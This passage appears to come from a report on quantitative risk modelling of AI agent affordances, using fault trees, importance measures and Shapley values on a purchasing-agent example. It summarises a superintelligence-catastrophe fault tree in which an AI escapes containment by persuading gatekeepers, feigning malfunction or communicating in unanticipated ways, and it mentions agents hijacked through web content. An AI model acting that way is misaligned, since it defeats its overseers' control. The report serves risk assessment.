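That is an average number of events, which differs slightly from the chance of at least one. If the events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. Analysts often skip this correction. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that adding up the probabilities of the cut sets is usually accurate enough when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. When the probabilities are higher, the sum can noticeably overstate the risk because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together.

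### Where memory and code execution belong

Persistent memory and code execution don't appear in this tree. They can turn one wrong payment into many, but the top event has already happened by then. A fault tree represents only whether the top event happens, so it leaves out factors that only affect how bad the outcome is.

Such factors belong in an event tree or a separate estimate of the consequences. An event tree works forwards from an event and branches at each point where things could go better or worse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagram called a bow-tie, which joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right, with a critical event in the middle. For the firm, the critical event is the unauthorised payment.

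Let the basic loss be $5,000, the cost of one wrong payment. With memory, the agent makes each wrong payment an average of four times before someone notices. With code execution, it pays an average of three invoices wrongly each time. The average loss per incident is

$5,000 × 4 × 3 = $60,000,

and the expected yearly loss is 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000.

An event tree separates the cases that these averages combine. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that someone notices after one round of payments in half of incidents and after seven rounds in the other half. Suppose also that the agent pays one invoice per round in half of incidents, and a script pays five per round in the other half. The averages are still four rounds and three invoices per round. If the number of rounds is independent of the number of invoices per round, each of the four branches has a probability of a quarter.

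| Rounds of payment | Invoices per round | Wrong payments | Loss | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $5,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | $25,000 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | $35,000 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | $175,000 | 0.05 |

The expected loss is still $12,000 a year, but nearly three quarters of it comes from the last branch. A firm that could not survive a $175,000 loss would want to know about that branch, which the average does not show.

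What goes in each tree depends on the top event. If the firm chose "the agent loses more than $100,000 in one incident", only the last branch would meet that definition. Memory and code execution would then be enabling conditions and belong in the fault tree instead of the loss estimate.

### What follows from multiplying

The expected loss is a product of several factors, so halving any one of them reduces it from $12,000 to $6,000. The firm could halve the frequency of both errors and hijacks, the probability that the agent can pay when one of them occurs, the approval check's failure probability, the number of repeats or the number of invoices. Halving any two of these factors leaves a quarter of the original loss, so the second measure saves only $3,000.

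The rule applies only to a factor that appears in every cut set. Web access appears in only one, so halving its probability reduces the frequency from 0.2 to 0.15. Halving hijacks without reducing errors has the same effect.

Halving the time a condition is present also may not halve the probability of harm. Suppose the firm connects the payment account on alternate days. If the agent holds its orders for those days, it will still place the same number of orders and make the same number of mistakes. The probability of a wrong payment falls by half only if the agent attempts half of the wrong payments while the account is disconnected and never retries them.

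Multiplying factors is also appropriate only when the harm can't happen without every one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against scoring the danger of an AI system by multiplying general properties such as its capability, autonomy, access and persistence. If any property is zero, the score is zero, even when the harm could happen without that property. A single action may have lasting effects even if the system never runs again, and a system with no tools can still influence the world through people who act on its output.

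If the purchasing agent can't make payments, it can't make an unauthorised one, so the product is correctly zero. But it could still recommend a fraudulent supplier to a buyer, who might then send the money. If the top event were "the firm loses money because of the agent", the tree would need another branch for this, and the ability to pay would no longer be in every cut set. The safest approach is to multiply probabilities within a cut set and add them between cut sets.

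Sienicki and Sienicki offer an alternative that doesn't make any factor necessary. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the relevant factors, the score is

σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The first sum contains each factor's own contribution, and the second contains the effects of pairs of factors. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula can represent a system in which access makes persistence more dangerous but neither is essential. Sienicki and Sienicki haven't calibrated the coefficients and don't treat the score as a probability. For a payment that clearly can't happen without an account, the cut sets are easier to check than the score.

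### When the factors depend on one another

The probability for an AND gate is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Analysts can replace P(B given A) with P(B) only if A and B are independent.

Stamatelatos and colleagues show how much this can matter with three identical components, each of which fails one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if one per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing defect, they fail together one time in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider results of one in a billion or lower fictitious, and a sign that the analyst has overlooked more likely routes to the top event.

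The approval check may have a similar weakness. An ordinary error by the agent could look odd to the employee, but a fraudster can make an invoice look like a genuine supplier's. If the check still missed a tenth of the agent's errors but half of the hijacks, the frequency would be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 a year, three times the original estimate. Testing the check only on ordinary errors would not reveal this.

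The factors that affect the size of the loss can also depend on one another. Suppose someone always notices large batches immediately, so that half of incidents involve five invoices paid once and the other half involve one invoice paid seven times. The averages are still three invoices and four payments per invoice, but the average number of wrong payments is six, not 12, and the yearly loss is $6,000. If the large batches are instead the ones that go unnoticed, half of incidents involve a single payment and half involve 35, for an average of 18 and a yearly loss of $18,000. The two averages are the same in both cases, so the firm also needs to measure how the number of invoices and the number of payments per invoice vary together.

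An affordance can also change how often the direct causes occur. Takehi and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests less often when they had tools. An affordance can also make errors less frequent, since the purchasing agent may use the web to check a price before ordering. Switching off web access in the tree removes the hijacks but leaves the error rate at one a year, even though the agent might make more errors without the web. In a tree made only of AND and OR gates, granting an affordance can never reduce the risk. An analyst who suspects that an affordance does reduce it has to estimate the error rate separately with the affordance on and with it off.

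### A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

Researchers have also used fault trees for much larger AI risks. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built one for a global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people create a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself, a process they call takeoff. The resulting superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

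- Superintelligence from an AI takeoff is possible.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

The list combines several types of factor. The first item is a fact about the world that no one can change. Creating the seed AI is an event and comes closest to a direct cause, while the failures of containment and of human attempts at goal safety are failures of safeguards. The tree doesn't need to separate these types because it is meant to show which combinations lead to catastrophe, but anyone adding frequencies and probabilities would have to separate them.

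Containment is the part of the fault tree closest to affordances. Barrett and Baum define it as any measure that restricts an AI so that no superintelligence gains decisive power. One form is confinement, which builds limits into the hardware or software, such as allowing the AI only to answer questions or disconnecting it from the outside world. Confinement appears in the tree as a decision that people can make, with an arrow showing that it influences whether a superintelligence escapes. Internet access doesn't have its own place in the tree.

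This treats a lack of access as a barrier that might fail, which seems right for such a capable system. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Barrett and Baum suggest that the AI might persuade its gatekeepers to release it, pretend to malfunction, or communicate in a way its designers hadn't anticipated. They also mention an argument that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes make it safer. An influence arrow can show access either raising or lowering the risk.

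The gate beneath "containment fails" is less convincing. Barrett and Baum use an OR gate, so containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the superintelligence fails. But their explanation describes an AI that takes off and is then not contained, which requires both failures and therefore an AND gate. An AND gate also fits their definition of containment better, because a superintelligence that remains contained has not gained decisive power. If each part had an independent 0.1 chance of failing, the probability that containment fails would be 0.19 with an OR gate and 0.01 with an AND gate.

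They are more cautious about efforts to make the AI's goals safe. Some of these take place before launch and others during takeoff, and it isn't clear whether both sets must fail for the goals to be unsafe, or whether one failure is enough. Barrett and Baum therefore draw a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggest assigning a probability to each possibility. If a and b are the probabilities of the two failures, which are independent, and w is the probability that the gate should be AND, the result is

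w × ab + (1 − w) × (a + b − ab).

With a and b both at 0.1 and w at 0.5, this is 0.1, which is far from both 0.01 and 0.19, so most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the structure of the tree. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities in their own tree because they considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

Nine years later, Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, still found the field divided. Some researchers described scenarios without estimating their probabilities, while others measured what models could do without tracing how those capabilities would lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. They recommend using fault trees or event trees to set out the scenarios and then estimating probabilities within that structure.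 Minimal cut sets can help analysts choose which scenarios to quantify first.

A simpler formula from Wisakanto and colleagues multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the formula doesn't assume independence. However, affordances such as internet access or a bank account have no factor of their own. They could affect both the second and third probabilities, and an assessor would have to break those down to see the effect of withdrawing one of them.

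### Feedback and adaptation

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system. Touzet and colleagues explain that assessors therefore can't conclude that a system is safe by examining its components separately and adding up their failure probabilities. Harm can result from how the components interact.

Suppose the firm installs a better model, and the agent's own errors fall from one a year to one every two years. The employee who approves orders rarely sees a mistake any more and begins to approve them without reading them properly, so the check misses 0.2 of errors instead of 0.1. The frequency of unauthorised payments from errors is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, the same as before. A fault tree that still used the old miss rate of 0.1 would have put it at 0.05. It would also have left out any increase in successful hijacks, which the same check is meant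 to catch.

Fault trees handle this sort of feedback badly because they can't contain loops. If system A sends signals to system B and B sends signals back, a tree that followed every cause would eventually list A's failure as a cause of itself. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut the loop by including only the internal failures of the system that sends the signal. That keeps the logic sound, but it leaves out harm that grows with each pass around the loop, as when an agent saves a bad lesson in memory, acts on it and saves the result.

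Another difficulty is that attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first 100 phishing attempts fail will use what they learned to design the next one, so a model that treats the attempts as independent and identical will understate the risk. Suppose a fraudster makes ten attempts on the purchasing agent. If each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If the fraudster learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43 per cent.

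Touzet and colleagues' main reply is that a tree doesn't have to be the final calculation. Analysts can use it to set out the causal steps, then turn it into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. In the firm's network, an arrow from the type of attack to the approval check would let analysts give the check a higher probability of failure for hijacks than for errors. They can also update the probabilities as evidence comes in.

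An ordinary Bayesian network handles dependence better than feedback. Like a fault tree, it can't contain loops, so the analyst has to copy the network for each week or month and connect the copies in sequence. For problems of control and timing, Touzet and colleagues describe another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which models the system as a set of control loops and looks for unsafe commands. In their example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late. This method is good at finding hazards that a fault tree would miss, but the firm would still need probabilities to work out how often those hazards lead to a loss.

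Another objection is that a fault tree can't list everything an agent might do. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against including unforeseen human actions because the list would be almost unlimited, and an AI agent that can write its own programs poses the same problem.

The enabling conditions are much easier to list than the agent's actions. The agent can make an unauthorised payment only through a route that moves money, however strange its reasoning, and a firm can search for those routes and test them. An analyst who can't say why the agent would attempt a wrong payment can still put "the agent attempts a wrong payment" in the tree as a single event, estimate a range for its frequency, and connect it to the ability to pay. The estimate may be poor, and the agent may find a route that the search missed, but the tree will still correctly show that closing every route prevents the payment.

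## Measuring how much an affordance adds to the risk

The firm can expect to lose $12,000 a year through its purchasing agent, but that total doesn't show how much of the loss depends on web access, memory, code execution or the ability to pay. Engineers quantify this dependence with importance measures. The four common ones measure different things, and one of them has the same value for every affordance that an agent already has, so it can't distinguish between them.

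### Four importance measures

Analysts calculate importance measures by changing one event or condition in a fault tree and holding everything else fixed. Let R be the present risk, R₁ the risk if the event were certain, and R₀ the risk if it were impossible. Let Rᶜ be the part of R that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | R₁ − R₀ | How much does the risk change when the event goes from impossible to certain? |
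| Risk achievement worth | R₁ / R | How many times larger would the risk be if the event were certain? |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R₀ | How many times smaller would the risk be if the event were impossible? |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Rᶜ / R | What share of the risk involves the event? |

Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using risk reduction worth to find the most an improvement could reduce risk, since no improvement can do better than making the event impossible. They recommend risk achievement worth for identifying the failures that people should take most care to prevent and plan for.

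An event's Birnbaum importance depends only on the rest of the system, not on how likely the event itself is, as Rausand explains in *Component Importance*. A safeguard that almost never fails can therefore have a high Birnbaum importance. Rausand also warns that definitions of these measures vary. Some writers, for example, use "risk achievement worth" for the difference between R₁ and R instead of the ratio.

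In the purchasing agent's fault tree, R is 0.2 unauthorised payments a year. The measures for three of the tree's events are:

| Event or condition | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has web access | 1 | 0.1 a year | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The agent can make payments | 1 | 0.2 a year | 1 | No finite value | 1 |
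| The approval check fails | 0.1 | 2 a year | 10 | No finite value | 1 |

If the approval check always failed, two unauthorised payments a year would go through instead of 0.2, so the check's risk achievement worth is 10. If the check never failed, or if the agent couldn't make payments, the risk would be zero. In either case, risk reduction worth has no finite value because its formula divides by zero.

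The table leaves out the direct causes, which are the agent's own errors and hijacks. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) points out that risk achievement worth isn't really defined for initiating events, because they have frequencies rather than probabilities. Setting the frequency of hijacks to 1 would only mean one hijack a year, which is what the firm already expects.

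### Affordances that the agent already has

Web access and the ability to pay both have a risk achievement worth of 1, the lowest possible value. The agent already has both affordances, so making them certain changes nothing. For most components, a value of 1 would instead mean that their failure makes no difference.

This follows from probability theory, whatever the system. Let A be the event and B the top event. Then

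risk achievement worth = P(B given A) / P(B) = P(A given B) / P(A).

The second step uses Bayes' rule, by which risk achievement worth equals P(A given B)/P(A). Since P(A given B) can't be more than 1, risk achievement worth can't be more than 1/P(A), a limit that Vrbanić and colleagues also derive. The limit is 10 for a check that fails a tenth of the time, and 1 for an affordance that is always available. Vrbanić and colleagues cite industry guidance for nuclear plants under which values above 2 count as significant. A firm that used this threshold would never flag an affordance it had already granted, because the affordance would always be available and its value could be at most 1.

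Risk achievement worth is informative for an affordance the agent doesn't yet have. If the agent had no web access, the firm would expect 0.1 unauthorised payments a year, and connecting it would raise this to 0.2. The risk achievement worth of web access is therefore 2, the same as its risk reduction worth once the agent is connected.

The ratio is undefined for the ability to pay, because the risk without it is zero. Birnbaum importance works in both cases because it is a difference. For the ability to pay, it is 0.2 payments a year whether or not the firm has granted that ability yet, which makes it the most convenient of the four measures for affordances.

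Risk achievement worth is still useful for safeguards, because it can show that a firm relies too heavily on one of them. Suppose training the employee who approves orders cuts the check's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.05. Unauthorised payments fall to 0.1 a year, but the check's risk achievement worth rises from 10 to 20, because two unauthorised payments a year would still go through without the check.

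If the firm instead leaves the check alone and adds an independent one that misses half of wrong payments, the frequency again falls to 0.1 a year. The original check's risk achievement worth stays at 10, because the new check would still stop half of the wrong payments if the original one failed. Vrbanić and colleagues give an example with the same failure probabilities and conclude that making a single safeguard more reliable can leave the risk badly balanced, even when it reduces the total as much as adding a second safeguard would.

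### Removing and adding affordances

The firm can also recalculate the expected loss without each affordance, including memory and code execution, which are outside the fault tree.

| Affordance removed | Yearly loss that remains | Yearly saving | Saving as a share of $12,000 | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | $6,000 | $6,000 | 50% | 2 |
| Persistent memory | $3,000 | $9,000 | 75% | 4 |
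| Code execution | $4,000 | $8,000 | 67% | 3 |
| Ability to pay | $0 | $12,000 | 100% | No finite value |

Without web access the hijacks stop, without memory the four rounds of payments become one, and without code execution the three invoices become one.

The savings add up to $35,000, or 292 per cent of the loss, because they overlap, although each figure is correct. When a hijacked agent uses a script to pay several invoices and pays them all again the next week, the firm could have avoided the second week's extra payments by removing any one of the four affordances. That money is therefore counted in all four savings.

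Risk reduction worths combine more easily, because they multiply. Removing both memory and code execution divides the loss by 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves $1,000. The firm saves $11,000, which is less than the $17,000 sum of the two separate savings. The worths multiply only because the example treats the number of repeats and the number of invoices as independent.

Another approach is to start with an agent that can make payments but has none of the other three affordances. Only its own errors can then cause a loss, which comes to 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 a year. Adding web access alone raises the loss by $500, memory alone by $1,500, and code execution alone by $1,000. These increases and the original $500 add up to $3,500, which is $8,500 less than the full agent's loss.

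The missing $8,500 comes from interactions:

| Combination | Loss beyond what its members and smaller combinations add |
|---|---|
| Web access and memory | $1,500 |
| Web access and code execution | $1,000 |
| Memory and code execution | $3,000 |
| All three | $3,000 |

Web access and memory interact, for example, because memory makes the agent repeat payments caused by hijacks as well as those caused by errors. Adding one affordance at a time to a bare agent would miss all of these interactions. Removing one at a time from the full agent would include them, but would count most of them more than once.

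### Dividing the loss with Shapley values

A firm may still want to divide the loss into parts that add up to the total, perhaps to charge each department for the affordances it asked for. The usual method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants. Each affordance's share is the average amount it adds to the loss, taken across every order in which the firm could have granted the affordances.

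The agent can make payments from the start in each of these orders:

| Order of granting | Web access adds | Memory adds | Code execution adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, memory, code | $500 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Web, code, memory | $500 | $9,000 | $2,000 |
| Memory, web, code | $2,000 | $1,500 | $8,000 |
| Memory, code, web | $6,000 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Code, web, memory | $1,500 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
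| Code, memory, web | $6,000 | $4,500 | $1,000 |
| **Average** | **$2,750** | **$4,750** | **$4,000** |

The averages add up to $11,500, the whole increase from $500 to $12,000. The rows also show that the amount an affordance adds depends on the order in which the firm grants them. Code execution adds $1,000 if it comes first and $8,000 if it comes last, so an affordance can look dangerous mainly because it is the newest.

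Dividing the extra loss from each combination equally among its members gives the same result. Web access gets its own $500, half of the $1,500 from its combination with memory, half of the $1,000 from its combination with code execution, and a third of the $3,000 that requires all three, for a total of $2,750.

Dividing the extra $1,500 equally between web access and memory is a reasonable convention, but no measurement could confirm it. The whole amount disappears if either is missing, so nothing about the agent makes each responsible for exactly $750. Mill would have said that the two together were the cause.

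Shapley values are therefore suitable for budgets and reports in which the parts must add up, but they don't predict the effect of a decision. Memory's share is $4,750, yet removing it from the full agent would save $9,000. If memory were worth between $4,750 and $9,000 a year to the firm, a firm that relied on the Shapley value would keep it, but would be better off removing it.

The shares also depend on which affordances the firm includes. If the firm adds the ability to pay as a fourth affordance that it can grant in any order, the ability to pay has a Shapley value of about $4,583, or 38 per cent of the loss, even though the loss can't happen without it. Memory's Shapley value falls to $3,000.

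Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, mention this tendency of Shapley values to give necessary factors too little credit. Their models multiply several factors together, and they avoid the problem by dividing the logarithm of the risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. For the purchasing agent, the three affordances multiply the loss by 2, 4 and 3, or 24 in all, and the share for web access is

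log 2 / log 24 = 21.8 per cent.

Memory's share is 43.6 per cent and code execution's is 34.6 per cent. Their shares of the $11,500 are similar, at 41.3 per cent and 34.8 per cent, and web access's share of that sum is 23.9 per cent. The logarithmic method can't assign a share to the ability to pay, because the loss without that ability is zero, and zero has no logarithm.

### Groups that matter when no member does

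Importance measures can also make a dangerous group of parts look harmless. In a 2000 letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed plans to use these measures to sort the parts of nuclear plants by their significance for safety. It warned that a group of parts can be significant even when no single part in it is.

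This matters when one decision affects the whole group. The letter describes a rule that put a part in the highest category if it met any of these conditions:

- Its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.1.
- Its risk achievement worth was above 100.
- Its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2.

Suppose a plant has 100 valves, each with a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004 and a risk achievement worth of 3, and no cut set contains more than one of them. None of the valves meets the rule, but together they account for 40 per cent of the risk. Inspecting all of them less often could make the plant considerably more dangerous.

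With AI agents, the group may consist of affordances that can replace one another. According to the inventory, the purchasing agent might be able to send money through the payroll system as well as the payment account. Suppose that whenever one route is closed, the agent sends the same wrong payments through the other. Closing either route alone would then save nothing, so each has a risk reduction worth of 1, but closing both would save the full $12,000.

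Fussell-Vesely importance would reveal the problem. Rausand defines it as the probability, given that the top event has happened, that at least one complete cut set contains the part. Each payment route belongs to a complete cut set every time an unauthorised payment occurs, so each has an importance of 1. An assessor who sees that a part has a high Fussell-Vesely importance but a risk reduction worth of 1 should look for another part that can substitute for it.

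The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also noted that importance measures depend on what the analysis covers, so leaving out fires or human errors distorts the results for everything else. The purchasing agent's figures have the same limitation, since they cover unauthorised payments but not leaks of the supplier list, which also depend on web access. The committee added that nobody knew how the thresholds related to the chance of damage to a reactor's core. It preferred to calculate how each option would change the risk where possible, and the firm can easily do this with such a small model.

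### Risk factors for existential catastrophe

Ord applies the same kind of comparison to humanity as a whole with his concept of an existential risk factor, which raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A risk factor's contribution is R − R₀, where R is the present probability of catastrophe and R₀ is the probability if the factor were absent. The EA Forum page also defines a security factor, which lowers the probability of catastrophe.

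Ord borrowed the approach from public health. Researchers usually divide ill health by disease, but they can also estimate how much of it would disappear without smoking, which contributes to many diseases. Similarly, Ord suggests that eliminating war between great powers might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century, including risk from catastrophes that war would contribute to only indirectly. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so that would be up to 1.7 percentage points.

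These contributions can overlap, as the firm's savings can. If war is dangerous partly because it would lead countries to deploy untested AI systems, some of the risk from war is also risk from AI.

A large contribution doesn't by itself justify a large budget either. *The Precipice* says that resources should ideally be proportional to each risk's contribution if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, although he accepts that it matters for setting priorities. In the firm's case, hijacks and web access account for the same $6,000 a year, but the firm controls only web access.

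### Where real estimates come from

Real assessors rarely have figures as exact as the purchasing agent's. In December 2025, SaferAI published a general method for estimating such figures and a set of cyberattack models that use it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a manageable number of scenarios that represent the wider risk.
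2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers don't use AI.
4. Choose evidence about what AI systems can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

The cyberattack models multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving between its computers. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step succeeded.

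Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but Murray, Barrett and their co-authors acknowledge disadvantages to using them. A detailed list of steps will leave out some routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, and multiplying their estimates can then produce a figure that doesn't correspond to any real attack.

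There is little direct evidence of how much AI helps with each step, so the researchers use benchmarks as proxies. They use Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts consider the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can reliably complete, then estimate the probability that an attacker with that model would complete a step of the attack. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value is in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them.

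The answers go into a Bayesian network, in which the benchmark score affects each part of the attack. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small companies by attackers in the middle of a five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the most capable states. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model has ten factors and uses five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to provide 50 estimates per round over two rounds.

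The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't be higher than 1. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline figure the researchers had supplied. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task linked to one factor, regardless of the task's difficulty.

The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences grow quickly when the factors are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 97 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI model's.

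Murray and colleagues relied on the AI model for the other eight scenarios and had a human expert check for implausible answers. With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, partly because the AI model gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which reduced the averages. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the estimates for systems that can complete every benchmark task are probably more relevant now.

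According to the methodology paper, a capability may be of little concern until an AI system also has a particular affordance. None of the nine models measures what an affordance adds, because they vary the system's capability and assume that attackers have full access to the system. The general method could measure this. An assessor could ask experts to estimate each factor for the same agent with and without web access, then run the simulation on both sets of answers. Experiments that turn the affordance on and off, and the firm's own records, would often be better evidence than benchmark scores.

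### Whether guesses are good enough

A reasonable objection is that this arithmetic makes guesses look more scientific than they are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Traditional methods assume that analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail, which is more realistic for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system. Experts also struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for Bayesian networks.

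There is a little evidence that expert estimates are more than guesses. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. But the test involved only one expert and three false estimates, and spotting a bad estimate is probably easier than making a good one.

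How much the guesses matter depends on what the firm wants to know. The $12,000 total could be far off because it is the product of five uncertain numbers: the frequency of direct causes, the approval check's failure probability, the cost of one wrong payment, the number of repeats and the number of invoices. If each number could be half or double its estimate, the total could be anywhere from $375 to $384,000.

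Those extremes require all five numbers to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a common way to represent this uncertainty, the lognormal distribution. An analyst divides and multiplies the middle estimate by an error factor to get a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. When five independent numbers each have an error factor of 2, the error factor of their product is

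2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

If $12,000 is the middle estimate, the range is about $2,500 to $57,000. That is too wide for an exact budget, but it is enough to show that a control costing $100,000 a year is unlikely to pay for itself.

The shares of the loss are more reliable than the dollar figures because some of the uncertain numbers cancel out. If the approval check misses 30 per cent of wrong payments instead of 10 per cent, every dollar figure triples, but memory's share is still 75 per cent. That share is 1 − 1/4, which depends only on the average number of times the agent makes each wrong payment. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that relative importances generally have smaller uncertainties than absolute ones.

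The ranking of web access, memory and code execution is still uncertain:

| Affordance | Uncertain number | Range | Share of the loss that removal would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | Hijacks a year | 0.5 to 2 | 33% to 67% |
| Memory | Times the agent makes each wrong payment | 2 to 8 | 50% to 88% |
| Code execution | Invoices the agent pays wrongly each time | 1.5 to 6 | 33% to 83% |
| Ability to pay | None | Not applicable | 100% |

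The first three ranges overlap, so the firm shouldn't restrict memory before code execution just because $9,000 is more than $8,000. Memory is more important only if the average number of repeats is higher than the average number of invoices. The ability to pay ranks first whatever the numbers are, because every cut set contains it.

Engineers can often rely on importance rankings even when their data are poor. In many past fault trees, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events contributed more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability. Importances also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so better data would hardly have changed the order. The savings from removing the purchasing agent's affordances differ by a factor of two at most, so the firm can't assume that its ranking would stay the same with better data.

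The firm can, however, use the measures to decide which numbers to improve. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating each factor's importance, and then putting most of the effort into data for the factors that matter most. The firm could put a harmless false entry in the agent's memory during a test and count how many simulated payments the agent makes before someone notices. It could also look up how many invoices the agent's scripts usually pay at once. Those two numbers would help a lot in deciding whether memory or code execution matters more.

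Sometimes the order of magnitude is enough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that his figures are meant to show only that. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that likewise gives risk levels in bands and requires assessors to document their assumptions.

Neither bands nor error factors allow for a branch that the assessor has left out of the tree, such as the payroll route.

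## Counting the absence of an affordance as protection

An assessor can also underestimate a risk by assuming that an affordance is absent. If the assessor accepts that a system "has no internet access", they set one of the probabilities in the calculation to zero, which removes every course of harm that needs the internet from the estimate. This may be correct, but the statement could also be false, or true only some of the time. If the affordance is absent only some of the time, something that goes wrong during its absence may still be there when the affordance returns.

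### Time at risk and peak risk

Suppose the firm needs the purchasing agent to make payments for only about seven hours a month, and the bank blocks its payments the rest of the time. The agent can then make payments for about 88 hours a year, or 1 per cent of the time. Process engineers call this fraction the time at risk. If errors and attacks come at random times and nothing else changes, the firm can expect 0.002 unauthorised payments a year instead of 0.2, and its average loss falls from $12,000 a year to $120.

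That average combines two different rates. For 99 per cent of the time the agent can't lose money through payments. During the other 1 per cent the expected loss builds up at the old rate of $12,000 a year, or about $1.37 an hour. This higher rate is the peak risk. An incident still costs $60,000 on average.

The average is the right figure for a yearly budget, but a manager deciding how carefully to staff the approval check during the open hours needs the peak. Averages can also obscure a risk that is split among many agents. If the firm ran 100 such agents and opened the payment rights of each for a different 1 per cent of the year, each agent's assessed expected loss would be $120 a year. But one of them could make payments at any moment, and the firm's total expected loss would be $12,000 a year, the same as with a single agent whose rights were always open. A rule that approved any agent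 with an expected loss below $1,000 would approve all 100.

If the agent saves its orders for the open hours, the discount shrinks or disappears, as it does for the account that the firm connects on alternate days.

### Failures that wait

The discount assumes that any failure that occurs while the rights are closed is gone by the time they open. This is reasonable for revealed failures, but unrevealed ones can remain until something depends on the part that failed.

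Bridges and colleagues explain the difference with a chemical reaction that takes eight hours. Losing the cooling can cause a runaway reaction only during a critical period of two hours. They warn against multiplying the frequency of cooling failures by the share of the year that these periods take up, because that assumes the cooling fails only during the critical periods. If a pump trips an hour before a critical period and nobody notices, it will still be off when the period starts.

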